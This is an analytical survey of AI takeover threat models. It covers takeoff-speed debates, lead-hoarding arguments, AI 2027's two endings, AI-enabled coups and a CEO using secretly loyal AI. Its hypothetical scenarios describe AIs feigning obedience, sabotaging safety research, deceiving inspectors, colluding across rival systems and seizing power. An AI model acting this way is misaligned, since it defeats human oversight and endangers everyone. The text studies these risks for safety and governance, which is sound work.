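The story's most serious problem is that no rival appears, even though the team members join because they believe someone less idealistic would otherwise build the same thing. Prometheus becomes superhuman in a weekend, but the team needs many years to turn its abilities into power, so the team's lead has to last for years. A company one year behind would have its own Prometheus around the time the team's news channels opened. If that company were less careful, it could sell games and software from the first week and grow faster.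 The team might get Prometheus to help sabotage such a rival, but Tegmark doesn't include this in the story.

The team also has to keep its secret for years. Tegmark doesn't say how many people know it. Suppose fifty do, including the lawyers, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of telling someone who acts on it. The secret then has a 37 percent chance of lasting two years and an 8 percent chance of lasting five. Other people could also work it out. A scientist might try to meet the brilliant colleagues who supposedly wrote the reports. Patent offices normally publish applications after about eighteen months and require the names of human inventors, so the team would need many people willing to take credit for work they couldn't explain.

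In Tegmark's account, resistance fails because change comes too fast and the losers disagree about what they want. Bankrupt industries fight one another for subsidies, while the left dislikes the cuts to public services but likes the falling poverty. The historian Yuval Noah Harari supported the general point in *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*, his review of the book, writing that political systems barely manage to make decisions on the scale of decades, let alone millennia. But a government can investigate a company that hides its owners, buys up news channels and bribes politicians without planning that far ahead. Tax inspectors and competition authorities already do such work, and intelligence agencies would have an obvious interest in a foreign network that was promoting cuts to their country's army. Tegmark's version with the raid is more believable on this point than the original.

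Armed dictatorships are a harder case, because they can censor the news channels and don't have to win elections. Tegmark deals with all of them in one sentence about coups and uprisings, and doesn't discuss what a ruler with nuclear weapons might do before losing power.

The team's persuasion is easier to believe where it comes with real benefits. Voters in the tale have better schools, cheaper medicine and new jobs, so they have reasons besides the team's videos to support its programme. But Tegmark has the programme win in nation after nation even though the stock market keeps falling, which threatens ordinary people's pensions, and many voters in rich countries would object to open borders and cuts to social services.

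These weaknesses make one another worse. Viewers trust the channels because they don't know that one owner is behind all of them, including the ones that appear to be on opposite sides. A single convincing leak could therefore end both the team's secrecy and its influence, and give governments a popular reason to investigate.

In *AGI achieved internally*, the AI consultant Alan D. Thompson (2023) republished the tale, replacing the Omega team with OpenAI or Google DeepMind and Prometheus with a future model such as GPT-7. The new names remove the team's first and simplest disguise, a reputation as harmless dreamers, because hardly anyone in 2023 saw these companies' researchers that way.

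## The 2018 and 2019 arguments about leads without a sudden jump

Tegmark's fictional AI Prometheus becomes superhuman over a weekend. Most of the takeover stories up to 2017 relied on a jump like this, and critics such as Hanson mainly replied that no jump would happen. In 2018 and 2019, several writers instead supposed that AI would improve gradually and asked what could still go wrong.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

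Bostrom classified takeoffs by their length, but people can disagree about when a takeoff starts and ends. In his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

World output grows by about 3 percent a year, so it doubles roughly every 23 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19 percent a year, about twice what China achieved in its fastest decades. A slow takeoff therefore gives the world several years of extraordinary growth before growth becomes explosive, while in a fast takeoff the economy may look ordinary until shortly before that point.

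Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, checked estimates of past world output to see whether the economy had ever skipped the slower doubling. One close case came after 1300, when output doubled in 300 years but had not doubled in the previous 1,200. But output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was recovery.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a worse version of a machine is usually easier to build than a better one. Before anyone has an extremely capable AI, somebody will have a slightly less capable one that is almost as useful. He thought even a crude forerunner of human-level AI would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018. But he expected other companies and armies to have systems nearly as good by the time anyone built it.

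Christiano considered human evolution the best argument for a sudden jump. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but no science or industry, so a small change in design seems to have made an enormous difference. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful at science or industry. AI developers try to make their systems useful, so he expected them to find the intermediate steps that evolution skipped.

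In a later exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied that a forerunner with nearly all of the technology may have hardly any of the effect. He asked which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. He argued that an AI able to hide only 95 percent of what it is doing has good reason to behave well, so it may give no warning of how an AI able to hide everything would act. He also thought regulation would keep weaker AI from changing the economy much, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval still takes months. He mainly expected economic growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly died.

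Yudkowsky's point about the economy has held up well so far. AI has become far more capable since 2018, while world output has kept growing at about its old pace. Christiano's four-year doubling could still come, but a government that waited for it would be responding late. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

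A slow takeoff in this sense could still be frightening. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

Christiano's essay keeps the acceleration in the takeover story but spreads it across many projects, so the gap between them stays small. Concealment is harder because everyone can see that AI is changing the world. The front-runner's opponents can resist more strongly because they have good AI too, although Christiano warned that governments would have only a few years to react and could easily fail.

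### Catastrophe without domination

An AI could do terrible damage without ruling the world. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Kaj Sotala, 2018) defined a "major strategic advantage" as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning serious harm on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. An AI that destroyed both humanity and itself would have had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one, because nobody would be left in charge.

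Sotala argued that superintelligence might not be necessary either. An AI could be dangerous if it were good enough at a single "crucial capability", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. How good it would have to be depends on the world's defences.

Sotala also questioned the assumption that a hostile AI would wait until it was sure of winning. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of taking over today and would have a 60 percent chance in a year, but a rival AI is 90 percent likely to act first. Waiting reduces its overall chance to 6 percent, so it should attack now even though it will probably fail. In a scenario he called "the wars of the desperate AIs", many systems reason this way and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. A small gap between AI systems makes it harder for one to rule but may make failed attacks more likely.

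In other scenarios the AI does not need to escape. In one, Google lets a strategy AI guide its decisions and becomes too powerful for society to stop, while code written by the AI quietly sabotages competing projects. In another, companies and governments gradually hand over decisions to AI systems because the systems do good work, until they depend on the systems too heavily to take the decisions back.

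Sotala's book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* also considers a community of AIs that trade mostly with one another because they can share ideas much faster than people can. The scenario comes from the writer J. Storrs Hall, who imagined such a community growing from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in a decade, which would mean doubling about every seven months. The community as a whole might be able to conquer the world even though no single member could.

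Sotala used the word "disjunctive" because any one of these routes could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Each alternative route adds to the total risk, whereas each necessary step in a single story makes that story less likely. Five independent routes with a 5 percent chance each give a 23 percent chance that at least one happens. The real routes aren't independent, since most of them require AI systems that act against people's interests, and preventing that would close several at once. Many of them also end without a singleton, so they make catastrophe more plausible without making it more plausible that one project would rule the world.

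### A project that hoards its ideas

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought a gradual takeoff could give one project or AI a decisive strategic advantage, and he put the chance at 30 percent or more. His opponents held that no project could out-innovate the rest of the world combined, and that coalitions would restrain any front-runner.

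Kokotajlo began with military history. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about the same advantage over the entire world of 1910 as a chess player has over an opponent rated 400 Elo points lower. The stronger player wins about 90 percent of such games. He wrote that one ship of a new type could sometimes defeat a whole fleet of the old type, and that modern fighter pilots could shoot down planes from thirty years earlier until they ran out of ammunition. He concluded that since the Industrial Revolution a thirty-year lead would have been enough to take over the world. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough.

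Some readers objected to these examples. One pointed out that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel, because the economy of 1910 could not have supplied a modern army. Kokotajlo thought Germany could have conquered western Europe first and used the industry there. The same reader noted that the United States had roughly a thirty-year advantage in weapons when it invaded Afghanistan but still failed politically. Another observed that a new kind of battleship gave its inventor only a brief advantage, since every country with suitable shipyards switched to the new design and the race started again. These objections concern conversion, which Kokotajlo's ratings mostly took for granted.

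He then had to explain how one project could get so far ahead. In his toy model, each project discovers ideas and decides whether to publish them or keep them secret. It can use its own secrets and everything published. Suppose ten projects each discover ten ideas a year, and only one keeps its ideas secret. After a year, the secretive project can use 100 ideas and each of the others can use 90. It is ahead of each of them even though together they have discovered nine times as many ideas. If ideas also speed up research, the gap in ideas will grow.

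The hoarder has to keep its secrets and fund itself in the meantime. Kokotajlo expected spying to become only a little easier even if research became much faster, because human spies would still need time to rise through an organisation. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. On funding, he noted that DeepMind had never made a profit and was costing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year.

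In the story he sketched, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early on. The front-runner starts a year ahead, and spying, leaks and sales reduce its lead to six months. He compared six months at that stage to 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But if progress were 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times faster for six months to match the thirty years in his historical argument.

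### Computing power, sales and a mistake about time

In the comments, Christiano objected that AI research depends on computing power, energy and data as well as ideas. He thought a project with more computing power than all the others combined would already account for a large share of world spending and would look more like a coalition of states than a company.

He also repeated his 2014 point that selling is a better strategy than hoarding, adding that a hoarder has less money to spend on research and so falls behind. If a company's technology did make it far more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world by selling products in the normal way.

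Kokotajlo doubted this, because governments would tax or nationalise such a company and rivals would copy it. He thought investors could support a hoarder for a few years, which might be all it needed. He admitted this would be harder in a rapidly growing economy, where this year's richest investors could soon be poor compared with companies that had reinvested their profits. A government could avoid this problem by taxing the whole economy to pay for a secret project.

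Another commenter, Wei Dai, suggested that a company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, much as Google does with its search engine. AI developers have since built large businesses this way, though doing so also gives their customers much of the AI's capability.

The project's small size was a further problem. One commenter estimated that a project spending a billion dollars a year made up about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it would need about seventeen doublings to become as large as the rest of the world. Kokotajlo's examples started with great powers, so they could explain only the last few doublings.

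In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, written in January 2021, Kokotajlo pointed out a mistake of his own that none of the commenters had noticed. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A front-runner with 30 secret ideas is three years ahead of rivals that discover 10 a year. If everybody's research then becomes ten times faster, the rivals can find 30 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the front-runner would need 300 secret ideas.

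Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car remains three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars, the time between them shrinks. The wind represents published ideas. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

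Faster progress doesn't solve the problem, because in the example a thirty-year lead at the old pace and a three-year lead at the new pace both amount to 300 ideas. The front-runner has to keep the same number of ideas secret in either case. It does benefit if leaks don't speed up along with research, because it then has to keep its secrets for less time. For this reason Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in earlier periods of rapid growth, but he was no longer sure the effect was strong enough.

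He recommended leaving the original post out of LessWrong's collection of the best posts of 2019. He still believed that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up, and he guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the most important research at the start of a takeoff would probably be able to win. Christiano had agreed that a major world power might pull ahead and win a war easily. They now disagreed mainly about companies and other small groups.

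### Three conquests

Kokotajlo thought a small group might gain control of a large one without outgrowing it first. In a 2020 essay he gave three examples from the early 1500s. Hernán Cortés invaded Mexico with about 500 soldiers. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 when he captured the Inca emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand men.

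All three conquistadors knew little about the places they attacked and quarrelled with their own countrymen. Kokotajlo argued that they won with somewhat better weapons and much more experience of dealing with unfamiliar peoples. If so, an AI might be able to take over with a similar lead in technology and cunning, without miraculous technology.

In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror wins a battle, gains allies and uses them in the next battle. In the discussion afterwards, he said that local allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army.

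One participant objected that this picture leaves out what the allies wanted. Mexico had many mutually hostile peoples, who looked for partners against one another. After the war, the Spaniards left most local power structures in place, worked through local elites, and treated the Tlaxcalans, important allies of Cortés, better than others. The allies saw Cortés as helping them in their own war. To repeat his success, an AI would need human factions that disliked one another enough to accept its help, which is not a demanding condition.

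The sharpest dispute was about disease. Matthew Barnett, a reader of the essay, argued that smallpox accounted for most of the conquerors' success. It wrecked the Aztec chain of command during Cortés's campaign. A few years later it killed the Inca emperor and many of his court, which led to a civil war before Pizarro captured the new emperor. Kokotajlo answered that even if disease reduced the empires' strength by 90 percent, they would still have been about a thousand times as strong as the invaders, and that disease did not help Afonso. Barnett replied that a society that loses 90 percent of its people may stop functioning altogether, and that Afonso mostly took trading ports.

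Kokotajlo added a warning that the lesson might apply only in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long history books. The timing of the smallpox epidemic partly supports him, since Cortés had won over the Tlaxcalans and captured the Aztec emperor before it struck. But it struck before Cortés took the capital, so nobody can know whether he would have succeeded without it. Pizarro's case is weaker evidence because civil war had already divided the Inca empire.

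Another reader suggested the East India Company as an example of a company that became a conqueror. It sent Robert Clive to Bengal with instructions to stay out of local politics, but he persuaded the ruler's army commander to change sides and won the battle of Plassey in 1757. The victory later led to the company collecting Bengal's taxes.

These cases make it easier to believe that a small group could turn a modest advantage into power over a much larger population. They give less support to the idea that such power would last. A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk noted that large premodern empires seemed limited to about 60 million people. The Mongol empire grew to about 110 million and then split within a generation.

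### Accounts with no single winner

In 1986, K. Eric Drexler expected that a "leading force" could overtake everyone else. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he described a future without a single superintelligent agent. He proposed the term "comprehensive AI services" for a large collection of systems that each perform limited tasks, such as translating a document or designing a chip. Some of the services develop new services, so the collection can learn to do almost anything.

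In this account, AI research can speed up dramatically without any machine that rewrites itself. One system suggests new methods, another trains models and a third tests them, while people choose what to build. Drexler therefore kept Good's feedback loop but removed the single agent that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had put at its centre. He also argued that a world that had already used such services to build strong defences could survive a hostile superintelligent agent. This resembles his old plan for active shields, but it no longer requires one power to build the defences first.

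The world Drexler describes is less protected against a takeover by humans. A government or company with much better services than anyone else could direct them all towards its own goals, because they would obey it. Customers may also want agents, because a system that can plan and carry out a long project saves them from coordinating dozens of separate tools. Developers have since built general models that work as agents, which fits Drexler's account poorly. But different customers use their copies for different purposes, as he expected.

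Christiano's *What failure looks like*, also from 2019, is less optimistic. He thought things would probably not go wrong through a sudden takeover by one powerful AI, and he described two other ways people could lose control.

In the first scenario, AI systems become very good at achieving whatever people can measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, or to make investors feel well informed than to inform them. The results look good for a while, and people correct the worst problems. But the systems increasingly shape the information that people would use to notice a problem. Human judgement gradually stops having much influence, even though no one seizes power at any point.

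In the second, training produces some systems that seek influence. They behave well because this earns them more responsibility, and people put them in charge of important work. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster disrupts society. Some of the systems stop cooperating, which causes further failures, and people find they can no longer run things without the systems. Christiano called this a "correlated automation failure".

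Neither story needs a front-runner with a large lead, a secret project or a clever way to turn software into power, because people hand over the power themselves. Resistance is weak because everyone depends on the AI systems and no single step seems worth fighting over. Christiano thought the loss of control would be permanent because people might no longer understand the systems well enough to regain it, or because the influence-seeking systems would prevent them from doing so.

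By 2021, Kokotajlo thought a version of the second story was perhaps the most plausible route to disaster. In the comments under his review, he described it more bluntly than Christiano had. Powerful AI systems would decide it was time to defect, form a coalition and overthrow the human order in something like a revolution.

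## AI 2027 and the scenario of a company head taking over

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo came to doubt that a company could keep a long lead while AI improved gradually. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), governments treat a lead of two months as decisive. The story describes month by month how a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its research and builds superintelligence. Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote it with the well-known blogger Scott Alexander and others, and they tested the plot in about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis.

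The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, says almost a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks. Rodriguez and Cox say the scenario has had millions of readers, including US Vice President JD Vance.

The story splits in October 2027. In one branch, AI systems escape human control and later kill nearly everyone. In the other, a committee of ten to twenty people controls the AI systems that run much of the world.

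### How OpenBrain gets ahead

OpenBrain trains its models to be especially good at AI research and uses each one to develop the next. The scenario measures the speedup with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI.

| Date in the story | Newest system | Speed of OpenBrain's research | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
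| 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times normal | American companies 3 to 9 months behind, China about 6 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times (2 with the latest Agent-1) | China steals Agent-2 in February |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | China is adapting the stolen model |
| June and July 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 times | American companies about 6 months behind |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 times | China 2 months behind, at 10 times |
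| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times | China 2 months behind |

These figures allow for bottlenecks that the older stories mostly ignored. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which the AI Futures Project rates as equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Although this equals the work of 1.5 million programmers, research goes only four times as fast, because experiments need scarce computing power and extra programming brings diminishing returns. The multiplier covers only progress in algorithms. Growth in computing power normally accounts for about half of AI progress and continues at its usual pace, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

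The takeoff therefore lasts months, whereas in Tegmark's Omega tale it takes a weekend. OpenBrain has a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and, if it keeps racing, a superintelligence in December. OpenBrain also could not work in a hidden room, because by 2026 its data centres draw six gigawatts, about as much as six large nuclear reactors produce.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's lead over China shrinks in calendar time but grows in research progress. In mid-2026 China is six months behind and OpenBrain works at 1.5 times normal speed, so China is missing at most nine months of research at normal speed. In August 2027 China is only two months behind, but OpenBrain's speed has risen from 10 to 25 times normal in those two months, so China is missing between 20 and 50 months of research. How much this gap matters depends on how quickly returns diminish, because a company that does years of research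 in weeks also reaches the limits of its methods within weeks.

The scenario attributes China's lag to a shortage of chips. In August 2027, China has 10 percent of the world's computing power for AI, OpenBrain has 20 percent, and all American companies together have 70 percent. The scenario offers less support for OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals. It simply places them three to nine months behind, although they can buy the same chips and hire from the same pool of researchers.

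### Spies, officials and a leak

Everyone in the story knows that OpenBrain exists and what it is trying to build, but the public doesn't know how good its newest model is. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the company uses the danger of its systems as a reason to tell the public less. In January 2027, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research. The only people who know what the model can do are the team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and the Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years.

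America's allies are therefore less likely to learn the secret than its main rival is. Britain has an agreement to test OpenBrain's models before deployment, but the company interprets "deployment" as release to the public, so British officials learn nothing about models it keeps internal.

In February, China steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in under two hours. A reader of Bostrom's book had asked in 2014 why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. In this scenario China can run the stolen model, and the theft helps it cut its lag from six months to two. But China has fewer chips to run the model on, so its research still goes more slowly than the leader's.

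The American government reacts by getting more involved in the company. It puts military and intelligence staff on the security team, demands clearances and eventually wiretaps employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. The company sidelines or dismisses people who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they will talk. In case things get worse, officials also consider seizing the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors, and they ask the Pentagon how it would attack China's.

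Meanwhile, OpenBrain has lost control of Agent-4, its best system. Training rewarded results, and OpenBrain could check honesty only on narrow questions, so Agent-4 has learned to look obedient while pursuing its own goals. It quietly holds back safety research that might expose it and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Older AI models and human researchers notice signs of this. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times* in October 2027, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

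In Bostrom's 2014 account, the front-runner could win because states failed to understand what was happening or had no time to act. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's opponents find out while they could still stop it, but the committee hesitates because China is two months behind and stopping alone might give China control of the future.

### The vote and the two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, whose purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. China falls three months behind and offers large concessions for a pause, but the President refuses because the United States is winning.

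Agent-5 gains power mainly by being useful. It gives officials better advice than any human can, designs profitable products and supports its requests with polished evidence. In the story, December 2027 is probably the last month when people could have regained control. The following year, the armed forces hand over more decisions to AI because they fear Chinese weapons, while China's AI argues in Beijing that American weapons require the same response. By the end of 2028, AI-run factories produce a million robots a month.

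OpenBrain's lead never gives it a decisive advantage over China. The American and Chinese AI systems expect to lose less by cooperating than by fighting, so they design a joint successor, Consensus-1, and present it to their governments as a peace treaty. Consensus-1 has no rival, which makes it a singleton by Bostrom's definition, but it arises from a secret agreement between the two systems. In mid-2030 it kills almost all humans with biological weapons because they are in the way of its factories.

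In the slowdown ending, the vote goes 6 to 4 the other way. The company cuts the link through which Agent-4's copies share their thoughts, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts the system down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English. Agent-4 could speed up research by a factor of 70 by then, but Safer-1 speeds it up by a factor of only 20, so China has caught up by December.

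To rebuild the lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AI projects of five American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power for AI from 20 to 50 percent. By February 2028, OpenBrain's research runs at 200 times normal speed, compared with 150 times in China. Safer-4, which obeys its makers, later makes a deal with China's disloyal AI, and in 2030 a bloodless coup brings down the Chinese government. Most countries then join a world government under obvious American control.

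A committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, controls Safer-4. They allow a fair election in 2028 and give both parties equal help from the AI. But the AI Futures Project doubts this arrangement could last. Either the committee hands its power to Congress and eventually the public, or it uses the AI to end democracy, in which case it could probably rule indefinitely. The scenario leaves open which happens, and describes its ending as muddling through with luck rather than as a plan. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, a plan that calls for a verified slowdown (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

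### Doubts about the lead and its use

Many readers took the title as a forecast. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* points out that nobody involved in the scenario seemed to expect events to move as fast as it depicts. The scenario's authors had chosen the most plausible next step at every stage, but in a real project some steps go wrong and cause delays. In November 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note explaining that 2027 had been the most likely year for AGI, but the authors' median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025, they had already pushed back their median date for a superhuman programmer by a year and a half.

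The speed of the takeoff matters more to the plot than its date. The authors thought AI progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they describe. If it were five times slower, a two-month lead would amount to only twelve days of progress at the published pace. The committee could then pause for safety work at far less risk, and the strongest argument for continuing would be much weaker.

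A more serious problem is that *AI 2027* has one dominant American company and doesn't explain why it has no close American rivals. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) concedes much of this. It begins by observing that several companies seemed to be competing for first place, and in its scenario OpenBrain enters 2027 with two strong American rivals only a month behind.

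Sceptics also doubt that an AI could talk its way into power. The AI Futures Project replies that Agent-5 uses ordinary lobbying and office politics rather than hypnosis, and that the people it lobbies already want to believe it is safe. The project adds that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

That reply makes the takeover more believable but also more dependent on human choices. The two endings differ because two of the ten committee members vote differently. If ordinary persuasion can win over officials who fear China, a treaty or better evidence about Agent-4 might change their minds. The AI's far greater ability becomes decisive only after humans have given it the factories and weapons.

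Hanson warned in 2008 that talk of a winner-take-all race can start one, and a vivid story about a two-month lead could have that effect on officials. AI 2027's authors deny that they are trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and say they hope the events don't happen. A reader may still remember the Chinese theft better than the warning about Agent-4. But the story hardly promotes racing, since the decision to race leads to human extinction.

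### Replacing the people a coup needs

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could seize a state, gives a reason why a committee of ten to twenty people could rule indefinitely when dictators with large armies have fallen. The report observes that every ruler so far has needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, civil servants can leak or delay, and workers can strike. If AI systems and robots do these jobs, a ruler no longer needs the people who might refuse. Drexler had already written in 1986 that states with advanced machines could do without workers and soldiers, but he was thinking mainly of existing dictatorships. Forethought explains how the same change could end an established democracy.

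The report describes three dangers:

- Open loyalty. A leader gets an institution to replace its staff with AI systems that obey the leader. A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow presidential orders, and a crisis could rush them into service before anybody settles what they should do with an illegal order.
- Secret loyalty. An AI appears to serve a company or government but really works for one person. If it helps to build later systems, it can make them loyal to the same person.
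- Exclusive access. A few people have the use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

The plotters would not need to automate a whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because the rest of the army did not intervene.

A lead over rivals makes all this easier. Inspectors with weaker AI may be unable to find a hidden loyalty in a stronger system, and the armed forces may have only one supplier whose products are good enough. Companies also use their models for months before the public gets them, and once research speeds up, those months could make an enormous difference in ability. Senior executives might demand unrestricted access while their employees lose it. When Forethought published the report, no rule required American companies to disclose what their internal models could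 do, so a few people could have kept a large advantage secret without hiding the laboratory itself.

Forethought also describes a shorter route from software to power. The Omega team and Yudkowsky's early AI had to outgrow or outwit every government from outside, whereas a coup plotter captures one government and its army from within. If that country leads in AI, it may then be able to dominate the others. The report argues in detail that a state could be captured this way but says little about how that state would defeat nuclear-armed rivals.

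Forethought recommends training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, having independent experts inspect them for hidden loyalties, and buying military AI from several suppliers. It thinks many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance, so even imperfect safeguards could prevent most attempts, though a determined leader might remove them. It also advises governments against merging AI projects, as the President does in the slowdown ending, unless merging is necessary to reduce other dangers.

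### The chief executive's plan

Alex Kastner drew heavily on this reasoning for AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which appeared in October 2025. He borrowed OpenBrain and the dates of *AI 2027*, but supposed that the company succeeds in making its AI obedient. He states four assumptions:

- Developers can give AI systems the goals they intend.
- Nobody can check with confidence which goals a system has.
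- One company and one country have a commanding lead.
- The head of that company wants power and takes the opportunity when it comes.

Kastner admits that the first two are in tension, because a developer who can't tell what goals an AI has will have trouble knowing whether training has worked. He adds that safety researchers at the leading companies tend to doubt the first. He leaves the fourth for readers to judge.

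The story then goes as follows:

1. In July 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive expects the government to take AI away from him. He wants a good future for humanity, but he also likes being in charge. He has private access to a version of Agent-3 that refuses nothing and keeps no records, and he asks it whether the company's future systems could be secretly loyal to him.
2. In August he goes ahead. AI systems now do most of the research, so few people would notice a change. He gets the last permissions he needs from a few submissive employees by telling them that he is investigating spies. Agent-4 comes out loyal to him, and nobody else knows.
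3. Later in 2027, the President creates an Oversight Committee and takes away the chief executive's special access. This is too late, because Agent-4 passes its loyalty on to Agent-5.
4. In early 2028, OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals. Agent-5 helps persuade the government to merge them into one project. Their suspicious leaders insist on having their own AI systems inspect Agent-5, but it is capable enough to deceive them, and officials dismiss their complaints as envy.
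5. In late 2028, Agent-5 spreads through the economy, the government and the armed forces. It gives everyone useful advice but gives the chief executive better advice, and it slightly favours him on social media. An ally of his wins the presidential election.
6. Over the following years he replaces the President's advisers with his own people. The President becomes a figurehead, and diplomats bring the real decisions to the chief executive.

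He never needs to use the hidden weaknesses that Agent-5 has left in the army's weapons. He also does not rule the whole world, because China keeps its own superintelligence and negotiates a division of the Earth and space. Kastner thinks full control would require disabling China's AI and its nuclear deterrent, which he thinks is possible if Agent-5 were much stronger than its Chinese counterpart.

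Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 percent if AI systems don't take over themselves. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is 50 percent likely would therefore give an overall chance of 1 to 10 percent. These estimates are guesses, and they leave out takeovers by small groups, which would raise the total.

Kastner adds a different kind of secret to the older stories. Tegmark's Omega team hides a superhuman AI from the world, and all its members have to keep quiet. In Kastner's story the world knows about the AI, and one man hides whom it serves, mostly from his own staff. He therefore has no fellow conspirators who might talk or turn on one another. But the story relies as heavily as the older ones on the assumption that one group is far ahead of its rivals. Kastner says a takeover becomes harder if several companies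 stay close together. If rivals were one month behind, as in the group's 2026 scenario, inspectors could use AI nearly as good as Agent-5.

### Would anyone notice?

In an online discussion of the story, one reader doubted that slightly biased feeds and slightly worse advice for opponents could make one man ruler of the country. He guessed that such methods might multiply the chief executive's odds by ten at most, for example from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. He compared Agent-5 to TikTok, which he didn't think could have put a much more pro-Chinese candidate in power. Many people want power and watch their rivals closely, so the losers would probably notice a manipulation large enough to matter. The AI would then have to discredit its accusers, and the takeover would no longer be quiet.

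Kastner answered that Agent-5 could tailor its influence to each person and coordinate it across the whole internet. He also stressed that the chief executive begins with some power and prestige, and could take credit for the AI's benefits. Another commenter thought Agent-5 would need only the skill of a top human politician, because there are millions of copies of it. The sceptical reader accepted that a wildly superhuman politician would probably succeed, but remained unsure how soon an AI would be that good.

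Another objection was that research on influence mostly concerns nudging large groups, and there is little evidence that the same methods can make a particular official do a particular thing. This matters for the plot because replacing a president's advisers depends on a few individuals. The story is stronger where the AI controls what officials can find out, such as when an auditor gets false test results, because the AI then doesn't need to persuade them.

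Kastner believes a government that took the danger seriously could prevent this kind of takeover, and more easily than it could prevent AI systems from developing bad goals of their own. It could require companies to be open about their internal systems, and monitor everyone who works on them, including the chief executive. He also thinks the plot is less likely if AI proves hard to align, because a government-led slowdown would bring officials into the company earlier.

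A company head plotting a takeover can't be sure the AI is loyal to him. An AI that would take power for him looks the same from outside as one that would use him and discard him later. One reader pointed out that to pass on a hidden loyalty, the AI must learn to get past the company's monitors, and it could use the same skill to pass on any other goal. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued more generally that an attempt at human dictatorship could make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotter has to trust the AI with the seizure of power and can't easily ask other people to watch it.

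## Later writing that gives the lead to a state or removes the single winner

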